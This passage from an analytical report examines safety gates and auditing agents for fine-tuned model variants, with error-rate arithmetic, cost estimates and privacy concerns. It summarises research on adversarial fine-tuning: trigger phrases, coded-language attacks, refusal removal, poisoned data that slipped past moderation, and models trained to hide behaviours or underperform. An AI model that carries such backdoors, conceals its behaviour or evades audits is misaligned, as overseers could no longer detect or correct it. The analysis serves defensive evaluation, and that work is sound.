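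Either rule makes mistakes when there are few prompts. With a fixed limit of 10% and 30 prompts in one category, four bad answers are enough to block a variant. A variant with a true rate of bad answers of 5% would fail about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would pass about 12% of the time. With 330 prompts in the category, both errors would fall below one in a thousand (own arithmetic).

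Testing more categories raises the false-alarm rate, because one failure is enough to block a variant. If a gate tests 13 categories, as OpenAI's does, and each has a 1% chance of failing a good variant, the chance of passing all of them is 0.99¹³, or about 88%, so the gate would block about 12% of good variants. To keep the total at 1%, each category would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% (own arithmetic). Both figures assume that the categories fail independently. In practice the failures probably overlap, so the gate would block fewer than 12% of good variants, but at least 1%.

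Retries raise the chance that an unsafe model gets through. If an unsafe variant has a 12% chance of passing and its maker trains and submits five versions, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 50%, assuming the attempts are independent (own arithmetic).

An advantage of a limit on change is that the judge's false flags cancel out if it has the same error rates on the base model and the fine-tuned one. In the formula above, the difference between the two measured rates is (s − f) times the true difference, so a judge with Llama Guard's error rates would understate a real change by 16% but wouldn't report a change where there was none. However, fine-tuning can change the style of the answers and therefore the judge's error rates, so the false flags may not cancel out. The service needs to test each base model only once, so it can do that thoroughly.

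The two rules also disagree about some kinds of variant. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Variant and category tested | Base model | Variant | Fixed limit of 10% | Limit of 5 points above base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent fiction: violence | 3% | 25% | blocks | blocks |
| Medical: advice | 20% | 22% | blocks | passes |
| Fewer refusals of harmless questions: illicit acts | 1% | 2% | passes | passes |
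| Fewer refusals of all kinds: illicit acts | 1% | 8% | passes | blocks |

A crime writer trains a variant on her own novels, and it now answers many prompts with bloody scenes. If the judge counts violent content as harm, both rules block the variant for producing more of it, even though that is what she wanted. Raising the limit for violence would let her variant through, but also one that gives real instructions for hurting people. A judge that can tell a violent scene from usable instructions would be better, but three of the four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested missed more harmful answers when the answers were written as stories, and the fourth, Llama Guard, wrongly flagged more safe ones. For this customer, the choice of judge probably matters more than the choice of rule.

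Suppose a clinic wants a variant that answers questions about doses and symptoms. SORRY-Bench has a group of prompts on "potentially unqualified advice", including medical advice, and counts answering them as unsafe. If the base model already answers many such questions, a fixed limit on unsafe answers blocks almost every variant, and the base model would fail too. A limit on the change from the base model is fairer here, though it would still block a variant of a cautious base model that learned to answer as the clinic wants.

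The measured rates are doubtful in this case. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Its judges worked without a reference answer, as a gate's judge would normally have to. The main danger in a medical variant is a wrong dose, and a judge without access to the correct dose can easily miss the error.

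Some users want a model that refuses fewer harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the adapter changes only that, the violation rate hardly moves and the adapter passes under both rules. But a gate that counted refusals on borderline questions would record the improvement as a loss of safety, and a limit on change would block the adapter. This is another reason to score harmful and harmless prompts separately.

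If the same user's adapter also stops refusing harmful requests, the fixed limit can miss the change. In the table's last row, the rate has risen eightfold but is still below 10%, so only the limit on change catches it. The limit on change is therefore more useful for personal adapters built on a careful base model, as long as the service always compares with the original base model. Otherwise a user could retrain an adapter every month and make it slightly less safe each time without ever triggering a block.

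A sensible gate would probably limit how far a model can change from its base model in every category, and also set a fixed ceiling for the worst harms regardless of how the base model behaves.

### Would the same variant get the same verdict twice?

The five-seed experiments by Fraser and colleagues, described earlier, are the most direct test of repeatability. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each of two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Each run made five passes over the data and saved a checkpoint after each pass, which gives 100 checkpoints across the two models, two datasets and five seeds. The other 50 of their 150 checkpoints seem to come from the Llama model trained on its own answers.

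The models were tested at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word. At 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, and at 0.7 its answers vary. The tests produced 432 sets of answers to the 440 requests, or about 190,000 answers (own arithmetic). A small Mistral model, trained for the purpose on 2,640 human-labelled examples, judged the answers.

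They varied four things:

- **Repeating the test.** They tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7. The results varied, and generally more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones.
- **Changing the seed.** The gap mentioned earlier, 0.73 against 0.82, came from Llama trained on Dolly for four passes.
- **Changing the temperature.** The Llama variants were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. The Mistral variants showed no clear effect.
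- **Training for longer.** With more passes, the rate either kept rising or stayed at its new, higher level.

The seed probably did matter, but by less than the full nine points, because this gap is the largest among some 40 groups of five variants. If each variant had answered its own random sample of 440 prompts, chance alone would typically spread five results over about five points, and sometimes over eight (own arithmetic). All the variants got the same prompts, which should make chance differences smaller.

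Lee and colleagues found a much wider spread. Three runs of the same recipe on OLMo-2-13B with frozen layers gave 23–63% unsafe answers. The seed also changed which harmful examples were in the training data and which prompts were in the test, so the spread is closer to what happens when a customer retrains on slightly different data.

A gate's verdict applies only to the weights it tested. If a service retrains a user's adapter every month, last month's pass is weak evidence about the new version. The verdict also depends on the test settings. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting that users can choose. A gate could approximate this by testing at temperature 0 and at the highest temperature allowed.

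Sending more prompts reduces the noise, but a variant whose true rate is at the threshold will pass about half the time no matter how many the gate sends. A service can avoid deciding close cases on too few prompts by sending extra ones when the result is close and stopping early when it is clear.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this on a commercial service. Partway through their tests of GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned Fraser and colleagues that it had flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because of ten test prompts about promoting political beliefs. They dropped those prompts and continued with the other 430. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because harmful prompts often got accounts suspended. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests, but a customer who tests a model with harmful prompts may look like an attacker.

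### One million variants

Error rates that are tolerable for a few hundred customers can be a problem for a million. Suppose a service hosts a million variants, one in 1,000 of them deliberately trained to be harmful. Suppose also that the gate catches 56.2% of these malicious variants and blocks 1% of the honest ones, the rates that *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* reports for an AI agent that audits fine-tuned models.

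| | Malicious variants | Honest variants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 562 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 438 | 989,010 |

The gate blocks 10,552 variants, and only 562 of them, or about 5%, are malicious (own arithmetic). Honest variants are so much more common that 1% of them far outnumber all the malicious ones.

The share of malicious variants is a guess, and the fraction of blocks that are correct depends heavily on it. If one variant in 100 were malicious, about 36% of blocks would be correct, compared with about 0.5% if it were one in 10,000. Better detection helps little. Even if the gate caught all 1,000 malicious variants, only 9% of its blocks would be correct, because the 9,990 false alarms would remain.

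Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half the blocks to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.056%. To show that a gate was that accurate, the service would have to run it on about 5,300 honest variants without a single false alarm, by the same formula as for clean prompts. A gate with 13 independent categories and a 1% false-alarm rate in each would block about 122,000 honest variants, far more than the gate in the example (own arithmetic).

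However, the example counts a block as right only if someone meant to make a harmful variant. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident, and a service has good reason to block those variants too. Suppose that 5% of the honest variants had become unsafe and that the gate caught them at the same 56.2% rate. It would then block about 28,600 unsafe variants and 9,500 safe ones, so 75% of its blocks would be right (own arithmetic). The 5% is another guess, and a method built to detect attacks may do worse on accidents. Still, a gate that detects attackers poorly can detect unsafe variants reasonably well, so a service should be slow to accuse the owner of a blocked variant.

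Testing the blocked variants a second time would remove only the false alarms that were due to chance. A medical variant that failed because the judge misreads medical advice will fail again with the same judge, and perhaps with a different one. The remaining option is human review. At 15 minutes each, the 10,552 blocks in the example would take about 2,600 hours to review (own arithmetic), and reviewers of personal adapters might have to read private material to understand what went wrong. A business customer can appeal or retrain after a false alarm, but someone whose phone trained an adapter overnight may not know it was tested.

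## What a fixed set of prompts misses and what an auditing agent adds

These error rates apply to requests like those on the gate's list. A variant can answer every listed prompt safely and still behave harmfully on other inputs, because fine-tuning can tie a behavior to some feature of the input, such as a topic, a format or a standing instruction. If no prompt on the list has that feature, the test can't reveal the behavior, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't help. In their experiment, Qi and colleagues deliberately planted the nonsense words as such a feature.

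A fine-tuned model can also pass a fixed set of prompts and misbehave on others without anyone having planned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked the variant eight general questions, 100 times each, and got no misaligned answers. When they reworded the questions to involve fishing or the sea, some of the answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of the replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The variant also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

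Repairing a variant can leave the same kind of gap. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which makes it misbehave on many unrelated subjects, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The misbehavior almost disappeared on plain questions but was ten times as common, though still only 0.41%, when the question asked for the answer in a code format. OpenAI suggests a similar repair, adding good examples, to customers whose variants fail the gate.

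These researchers deliberately included the bad examples, and most people's emails contain nothing like them, so the results don't show how often a personal adapter would go wrong. They do suggest checking inputs that resemble the training data, because the misbehavior appeared on those inputs and a personal adapter's owner will send it similar ones every day.

### An agent that reads the training data first

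One remedy is *tailored probing*, in which the tester reads the training data, guesses what the variant may have learned and writes prompts to check. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this job to an *auditing agent*, a language model that runs an investigation by itself and chooses which tools to use. The example of a million variants above uses their detection rate.

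They made 13 variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Eight copied attacks from the research literature:

- Two made the model drop its refusals under a particular standing instruction.
- Two taught it to converse in a code.
- Two trained it to write insecure code, in one case only after a trigger phrase.
- One buried a few manipulative examples in a large ordinary dataset.
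- One used lists of numbers written by a misaligned model, which can pass on that model's traits even though the numbers look meaningless.

The five benign variants were trained on two general datasets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), protein sequences linked to diseases, Kashmiri texts, and insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

Egler and colleagues report that the attacks got past OpenAI's existing defenses. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets, but it flagged about 11% of the harmless HelpSteer examples, including a reflection on death. When the researchers hid manipulative examples in HelpSteer, the tool flagged none of them.

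The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, with no extra training. The stronger Opus 4 refused to work with some of the material because of its own safeguards. The agent could read individual training examples, ask the variant and its base model the same question, and run the 330 harmful prompts that Qi and colleagues had used. It could also tailor that benchmark, for example by adding the standing instruction from the training data or translating every prompt into the variant's code. It could write and run Python programs and have a smaller model summarize the whole dataset. An audit with the simplest tools took about 20 steps and several minutes, and cost about a dollar.

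At the end of each audit, the agent gave the variant a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues audited every variant 20 times with each set of tools, or 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign variants per set.

They also published an excerpt from one audit report per variant, and these excerpts show how much tailoring can matter. Five of them give harmful-answer rates for both kinds of prompt:

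| Attack (one audit each, Egler and colleagues) | Standard prompts | Prompts fitted to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient persona | 10% | 84% |
| Policy talk first, then compliance | 0.7% | 31% |
| Trigger phrase | 6% | 40% |
| Code hidden in verse | 14% | 35% |
| A few bad examples among many | 2% | 51% |

On the standard prompts, the five benign variants scored between 1.7% and 7.3%. A gate with an 8% threshold would have passed all five, along with at least four of the eight attacks. Those four are three from the table and the one built on number lists, which scored 4.3%, slightly below its base model.

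In the code attacks, the agent worked out the code from a few training examples, wrote a harmful request in it and sent it to both the base model and the fine-tuned variant. For one of the two codes, the base model replied that it couldn't read the message, while the variant answered in detail. No fixed list of prompts could contain that request, because the attacker had chosen the code.

### What each tool added

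A lower threshold on the risk score catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The table shows the share of attack audits that ended in an alarm at thresholds allowing false-alarm rates of 0%, 1% and 5%.

| Tools (Egler and colleagues) | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
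| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, summary of the data | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Everything except Python | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, ten audits plus a further auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

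When the agent questioned both models freely without the training data, it caught only 1.4% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, because it had no information about what to ask. The standard benchmark alone caught 19.4%, and it isn't clear that the agent improved on the benchmark score. In the published excerpts, a simple 8% cutoff on that score would have caught at least three of the eight attacks without blocking any benign variant. I calculated this from the excerpts and chose the cutoff after seeing the results.

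Once the agent had read the data, tailoring the benchmark raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 5% rate, the standard benchmark did just as well. The agent apparently identifies many of the same variants as suspicious with either benchmark, and the tailored one mainly gives it evidence for scoring attacks above harmless oddities.

In the last row, another auditor read ten separate audits of the same variant, investigated further and gave the final score. This raised detection at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4% without new tools. A single agent may focus too much on the examples it reads first, and ten agents will have read different ones.

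More tools didn't always help. Letting agents question the model as well as inspect the data lowered detection from 18.1% to 5.6% at zero false alarms, and by about three points at the other two false-alarm rates. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors for testing such agents, and looked into the causes. Some agents ignored a useful tool, and others trusted a poor one too much. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries spent their questions on ideas from the summaries.

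### How far to trust the 56%

The headline result depends on a single audit. With all tools, a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, and one of the 100 benign audits scored 9. Avoiding that alarm means raising the threshold to 10, which cuts detection from 56.2% to 6.2% because only 10 of the 160 attack audits scored 10 (own arithmetic). If that benign audit had scored 8, the agent would have caught 56.2% of attacks with no false alarms. The Python tool's apparent improvement from 4.2% to 56.2% is probably also due to chance, since the two sets of tools perform equally at a 5% false-alarm rate. The ten-audit result looks more reliable because it hardly changes between the columns.

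One alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.7%, by the same 95% standard as before (own arithmetic). At that rate, a service with a million benign variants would block about 47,000 of them instead of about 10,000. The 100 audits aren't independent, since they cover the same five variants 20 times each. Even five benign variants that never set off an alarm would rule out only false-alarm rates above 45% (own arithmetic).

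*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) uses a larger benign set but tests a different method, which looks for a bias planted in a single task. In three runs on 48 clean variants, the method flagged one, two and one of them, or 4 of 144 checks. Three of those alarms came from the same variant, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer on one task, where the base model never used it. The method can't tell a planted habit from one learned from harmless data, and a personal adapter is supposed to learn habits of the second kind.

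Some of the agent's "false" alarms were also justified. The protein variant analyzed sequences for their weapons potential, which its base model refused to do. The Kashmiri variant tried to answer a question about bombs in Kashmiri, though the result was mostly gibberish. In one audit, the Alpaca variant listed ways to destroy property in reply to a lightly disguised request that the base model had recognized and refused. Egler and colleagues counted these variants as benign because nobody had meant any harm, but a gate should also catch unintended harm.

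A good enough auditor can probably get a harmful answer from any model, including the base model, and Egler and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their setup. Their agent was able to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, which helps to separate faults introduced by fine-tuning from those the base model already had.

Whether a dataset is benign can depend on the model. Dubiński and colleagues retested one of the five benign datasets, the insecure code for teaching. When the questions were worded like the training data, GPT-4o, which Egler and colleagues had used with this dataset, gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 gave them 7.1% of the time. Both models looked aligned on plain questions. A service that approved this dataset once and skipped the test for the next base model would have made a mistake.

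The 56.2% also averages eight attacks in equal numbers, and nobody knows what mix a real service would face. The agent caught every type at least once, but it caught the number-list attack least often, and sometimes for a doubtful reason. It tended to suspect the wording of the prompts when the problem was in the numbers. An attacker who knows about the agent could also try to confuse or mislead it through the training data. The researchers tried to distract it and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed.

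Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind current models. With only the data and questions, it caught 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 16.6% for OpenAI's o3, while Qwen 2.5 72B rarely drew out harmful answers. A better auditor should help, especially with the coded attacks, since the agent's ability to learn a code from a few examples was new. But better models also come with stricter safeguards, and a model that refuses to write harmful prompts can't do this job, as Opus 4 showed. A service would probably need a special version of the model.

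### Audits that look inside the variant

Egler and colleagues examined the variants without access to their inner workings and suggested that such access would improve detection. A company that runs the variants has this access and can read their *activations*, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes a text.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a way to make a variant describe what it has learned. They first trained hundreds of variants of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known peculiarity, such as playing down fire risks. Then they trained one more adapter, shared by all the variants, that made each one state its peculiarity when asked. In the earlier formula, the model under test becomes W plus the variant's correction plus the shared adapter's correction. The service can attach the same adapter to any new variant of that base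 model, including variants with behaviors absent from the adapter's training.

They tested it on nine variants with attacks hidden in a code, similar to the two variants in the Egler experiment. Another model used each variant's statements to list the five most likely behaviors, and a run counted as a success if one of the five was correct. On average, 57.8% of runs succeeded, and seven of the nine variants had a success at least once in five runs. The variants' statements described answering harmful requests but never mentioned the code.

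This success rate measures something different from the 56.2% of Egler and colleagues, though the two numbers are close and this method needs no training data. Five guesses per variant is generous, and the success rate doesn't measure how often the method would accuse a harmless variant. In a related test, which only hints at that rate, the shared adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from models that underperformed on purpose and in 15.8% from comparable models that didn't. The method also worked better on larger models. Its accuracy on familiar kinds of behavior rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion, so it would probably be weak on the small models that fit on a phone.

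Reading the activations directly has mixed results. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an agent that could see the differences between a variant's activations and the base model's was much better at identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning than an agent that could only ask questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to describe such differences in words, and that model identified a variant trained on risky financial advice from a prompt unrelated to money.

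Sheshadri and colleagues gave these tools a harder test. They hid one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had ten guesses at each model's behavior. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse, and on the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered the agent's success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

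Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their shared adapter on the same collection and 53% for the next best tool. Their adapter's result is one point higher than the 58.0% from Sheshadri and colleagues. All 56 models contain a hidden behavior, so neither result includes a false-alarm rate.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) makes the strongest claim for using activations. The method runs 10 to 30 prompts through the base model and the fine-tuned variant, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a middle layer, filters out differences that appear to be only stylistic, and measures the remainder. It perfectly separated clean variants from those with as little as 1% harmful training data, although the contaminated variants gave no harmful answers until that share reached 7.5%.

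These results call for caution for several reasons. The models had 0.5 to 2 billion weights, the harmful data were all bad medical advice, and the test prompts came from the same field, so someone had to know which field to test. Parekh claims perfect separation on four kinds of model in the abstract, but the detailed results give scores of at least 0.95 (1 is perfect) for only three, at 5% contamination. The claim that the answers looked harmless rests on 30 prompts, and 30 clean answers rule out only harmful-answer rates above 9.5%. The false-alarm rate of less than 2.5% is calculated from Parekh's threshold, assuming that clean variants' scores follow a bell curve. A service would need a rate measured on many different clean variants.

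Another weakness of most of these studies is that the researchers planted the behaviors they then looked for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success with planted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviors may be easier to find. For personal adapters, the main worry is that refusals will weaken by accident, and a method that finds secret loyalties may or may not detect this.

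### Reading someone's messages to test their adapter

In the Egler experiment, detection was poor without the training data. This is a minor problem for a business customer, since OpenAI and Microsoft already scan uploaded files. Elsewhere, the data may not be available. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) notes that public collections of adapters rarely include their training data, and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives privacy rules as the main reason auditors often can't get even a small part of the training data.

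A personal adapter could be trained on years of someone's messages. A scan that returns only a verdict intrudes much less than an agent that reads those messages and reasons about them in writing. The agent's reports quote the training data as evidence, and Egler and colleagues also told the summarizing model to copy suspicious examples word for word so that the agent could reuse them as prompts. The log of such an audit would therefore contain the owner's most unusual messages, many of them written by friends and relatives who never agreed to this use. The researchers also used Anthropic's models to audit variants made at OpenAI, which meant the data passed through a second company, so a service with private data would want to run the auditor itself.

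Private messages are also hard to audit because they are full of nicknames, running jokes and half-sentences that only two people understand. An auditor looking for codes and triggers could easily find these suspicious. None of the five benign datasets in the Egler experiment resembled private messages, so the experiment's false-alarm rate may underestimate the rate for personal adapters.

A service could avoid reading the training data and rely on activations or a shared introspection adapter instead. This protects the wording of the messages but may still reveal their subject. If an agent can tell from activations what a variant was trained on, whoever inspects a personal adapter may learn that its owner has been writing about an illness or a divorce. An adapter trained on the owner's phone and uploaded afterwards would also reveal some of this.

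As a compromise, a program could tailor the test without an auditing agent. It would take the format, language and standing instruction from the training data, rewrite the standard harmful prompts to match, and keep only the resulting violation rate. It could run in a private workspace like the one Microsoft uses for its gate. If the program picks the right features, this would cover the accidental failures that Dubiński and colleagues describe, in which the model misbehaves on prompts that resemble the training data in form or topic. It would probably miss a planted trigger or an unusual code, because finding those takes an agent that can form a hypothesis and test it. The owner of a blocked adapter would also get only the violation rate, with no example of what went wrong.

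## The cost of a gate beside the cost of training an adapter

A gate runs again for every new variant, so the same list of prompts can add little to the cost of a business customer's $100 job but cost several times as much as training a personal adapter.

### What goes into the bill

For a fixed set of prompts, testing one variant costs

C = L + n × (g + j)

where n is the number of prompts, g is the cost of generating one answer, j is the cost of judging it, and L is the cost of loading the adapter.

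Most services price generation by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists prices per million tokens of $0.195 for reading input, $0.60 for writing output and $0.44 for training. If a harmful request has 100 tokens and the answer has 300, g is about $0.0002, and 330 answers cost 6.6 cents (own arithmetic). The calculations below use the same lengths unless otherwise noted.

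Real answers can be much longer, because Qwen3-8B reasons before it answers unless the caller switches this off. At 2,000 tokens per answer, reasoning included, the 330 answers would cost about 40 cents (own arithmetic). Switching the reasoning off could save money, but the gate might then test the variant in a different mode from the one users get.

Judging a model's answers can cost far more than generating them. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) studied a method that suppresses a model's refusals by editing its activations while it runs. They sent 100 prompts, half of them harmful, to ten models with and without the edit, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label each answer as a refusal or not. The 2,000 judgements used 1,382,777 tokens and cost $5.07, or about $0.0025 each. At that price, judging 330 answers costs $0.84,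 and judging 330 answers from each of a million variants costs about $840,000, excluding the cost of generating them (own arithmetic).

Even that figure may be too low for a gate, because this judge only had to recognize a refusal. A judge of harm may also need the provider's policy in its instructions, as the GPT-4 judge in the Qi experiments did, and the policy adds tokens to every judgement.

A specialized classifier is much cheaper. Llama Guard 4 costs $0.20 per million tokens on Together AI, another fine-tuning service, according to Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026). If it read as many tokens as GPT-5 did, 330 judgements would cost 4.6 cents, about an eighteenth as much (own arithmetic). Whether the saving is worth it depends on the errors. Agnihotri and colleagues had two people label 200 of the answers and compared refusal counts. GPT-5's counts had a correlation of about 0.98 with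 the human ones. Simple matching of refusal phrases, which costs next to nothing, reached about 0.75, and one open model used as a judge had a negative correlation. (The researchers reported no error bars, and gave "Too expensive" as the reason.)

Including 6.6 cents for generation, the whole test costs about 90 cents with GPT-5 as the judge and 11 cents with Llama Guard 4. A million tests would cost about $900,000 with GPT-5 or $110,000 with Llama Guard 4 (own arithmetic).

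These totals leave out the cost of loading, which can be almost nothing or one of the larger items. Copying an 8 MB adapter to a graphics processor takes less than a thousandth of a second over a link that moves 20 GB per second (own arithmetic). But if the service starts a separate copy of the base model for each variant, it pays for the processor during every start-up. Fireworks AI charges $7.00 an hour for an H100, a common data-center processor, according to Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026). At that rate, a five-minute start-up costs 58 cents (own arithmetic).

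Fireworks AI's *Cost structure* lets customers avoid this by attaching up to 100 adapters to one deployment of the base model. When 100 variants share the same five minutes, the cost is 0.6 cents per variant. A gate can put the 33,000 requests for those variants in one queue and process them in batches that mix variants. It always has enough requests to fill a batch, unlike the owner of a personal adapter.

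Services often store the computation for input they have already read and charge less when that input is repeated. Thinking Machines charges a fifth of the normal price for repeated input on Qwen3-8B. One variant generally can't reuse another's computation, even though they all get the same prompts, because each adapter changes the computation. The judge can reuse the computation for its instructions because they are the same every time.

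The number of prompts affects the cost of a gate most, because both generation and judging scale with it. A test of 330 prompts with no violations puts the overall violation rate below 0.9%, but the same assurance in each of OpenAI's 13 categories would require 4,290 prompts. That would cost about $11.70 per variant with GPT-5 as the judge, or $1.45 with Llama Guard 4. Testing at two temperatures would double both figures (own arithmetic).

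### What an auditing agent costs

The cost of an agent is harder to predict because the agent decides what to do next. When the agent only read the training data and questioned the models, Egler and colleagues' audits cost about $1 on average. Their fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's service cost $120 on average, so an audit added less than 1%.

The $1 agent doesn't match the detection rates of the better-equipped agents. The researchers note that the benchmark and the data summaries increased cost and duration but give no figures. Part of the increase comes from how the benchmark tool works. The agent has to run the benchmark separately on the base model and the variant. After a run, it receives all 330 questions with the answers and labels, which would be about 130,000 tokens at the lengths used here. Those tokens stay in the agent's context, so they may add to the cost again at each later step.

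The cost of the summaries grows with the dataset, because a smaller model reads the training data in groups of 100 examples. The personal histories in the study by Tan and colleagues averaged between 56 and 960 items, or one to ten groups. For personal adapters, the benchmark would probably cost more than the summary.

Ten audits cost about $10 per variant, so the version with ten audits and a further auditor must cost more than that. For a million variants, one simple audit each would cost about $1 million, and the ten-audit version would cost more than $10 million (own arithmetic).

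The 1% figure also holds only when the training job is expensive. Training for the ten-example attack of 2023 cost less than $0.20, according to Stanford HAI, so one simple audit would cost at least five times as much.

If a service sets aside 1% of the training price for testing, a $120 job leaves $1.20, enough for about 470 judgements by GPT-5. A $0.20 job leaves $0.002, less than the price of one judgement (own arithmetic).

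### What adapters cost now

Personal adapters are at the cheap end of this range. For example, training for three passes on a history of 500 items, each 200 tokens long, takes 300,000 tokens.

Training a Qwen3-8B adapter on these tokens costs 13 cents on Tinker, the Thinking Machines service (own arithmetic). Together AI charges $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA training on models of up to 16 billion weights, according to CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*. At that rate the tokens would cost 14 cents, but Together AI's *Pricing* lists a minimum charge of $4.00 per job, with exceptions for some models.

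A service that rents processors itself can train an adapter for less. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates about $0.09 per million tokens for an 8-billion-weight model on a rented A100, an older data-center processor, which would bring the personal adapter down to 3 cents. Huynh's company rents out processors and competes with Tinker, so it has an interest in making renting look cheap. The estimate also assumes the processor is always in use and leaves out the engineers' time.

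Large models cost much more to adapt, and testing them costs more too. Tinker's training price for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, is $32 per million tokens, so training on the same history would cost $9.60. Generating 330 short answers costs about $2.70, but this model always reasons before it answers. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the test would cost nearly $17, well above the price of training (own arithmetic).

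Training and output prices are of the same order for both models, so the share of the cost that goes to generation depends less on the model than on the number of tokens in the test and in the training data. For Qwen3-8B, 330 short answers would cost less than 1% of the training run only if the run used more than about 15 million tokens (own arithmetic). That is 50 times the size of the personal history in the example, but a third of the size of the job that Huynh gives as a typical small one.

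Cheaper computing won't necessarily close this gap. Huynh reports that Tinker raised its prices in July 2026, by about 50% for reading and writing and about 10% for training. A gate reads and writes but never trains, so testing became more expensive relative to training. Prices have also fallen since. Huynh listed an upcoming price of $1.995 per million output tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, but Thinking Machines now charges $0.807.

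### Adapters without a training run

A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network, makes adapters cheaper still. In this case, it outputs the adapter's matrices A and B. After being trained once on many tasks or users, it can produce an adapter for a new task or user in seconds, in a single pass and without another training run. Sakana AI's Text-to-LoRA does this from a written description of a task, and Profile-to-PEFT does it from a user's profile.

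The price of having a model read the profile once gives a rough estimate of the cost. At Qwen3-8B's input price on Tinker, reading a 10,000-token profile costs about a fifth of a cent. The true cost could be lower, because a real hypernetwork may use a smaller model to read the profile, or higher, because its developer also has to recover the cost of training it.

The table shows how many GPT-5 judgements 1% of each price would buy.

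| Adapter | Price to make | Judgements for 1% (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Average job in the audit study (Egler and colleagues) | $120 | 470 |
| 50 million tokens on Qwen3-8B, Tinker | $22 | 87 |
| Small job at Together AI's minimum | $4 | 16 |
| The 2023 attack, upper limit | $0.20 | 0.8 |
| Personal adapter, 300,000 tokens, Tinker | $0.13 | 0.5 |
| The same on a rented A100 | $0.03 | 0.1 |
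| Hypernetwork, 10,000-token profile | $0.002 | 0.008 |

With Llama Guard 4 as the judge, 1% of the Tinker price of a personal adapter would pay for about four prompts, including the answers. For adapters made by the hypernetwork, it would take 1% of the cost of 17 adapters to pay for one prompt.

Making a million adapters with the hypernetwork would cost about $2,000. Testing them all with 330 prompts each would cost about $110,000 with the cheap judge and $900,000 with GPT-5 (own arithmetic), so almost the entire cost of a new adapter would come from checking it.

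### Is the training price the right yardstick?

The price of training is a poor guide to how much testing a variant needs. The 2023 attack is among the cheapest jobs in the table, yet it removed most of the model's refusals. If the testing budget were proportional to the training price, the resulting variant would get less than one judgement, while a variant trained on an accountant's large, harmless dataset would get hundreds. An attacker who knew this rule would keep the training job small to limit the testing. The comparison does make sense to a customer, who sees one bill and won't mind paying 1% more.

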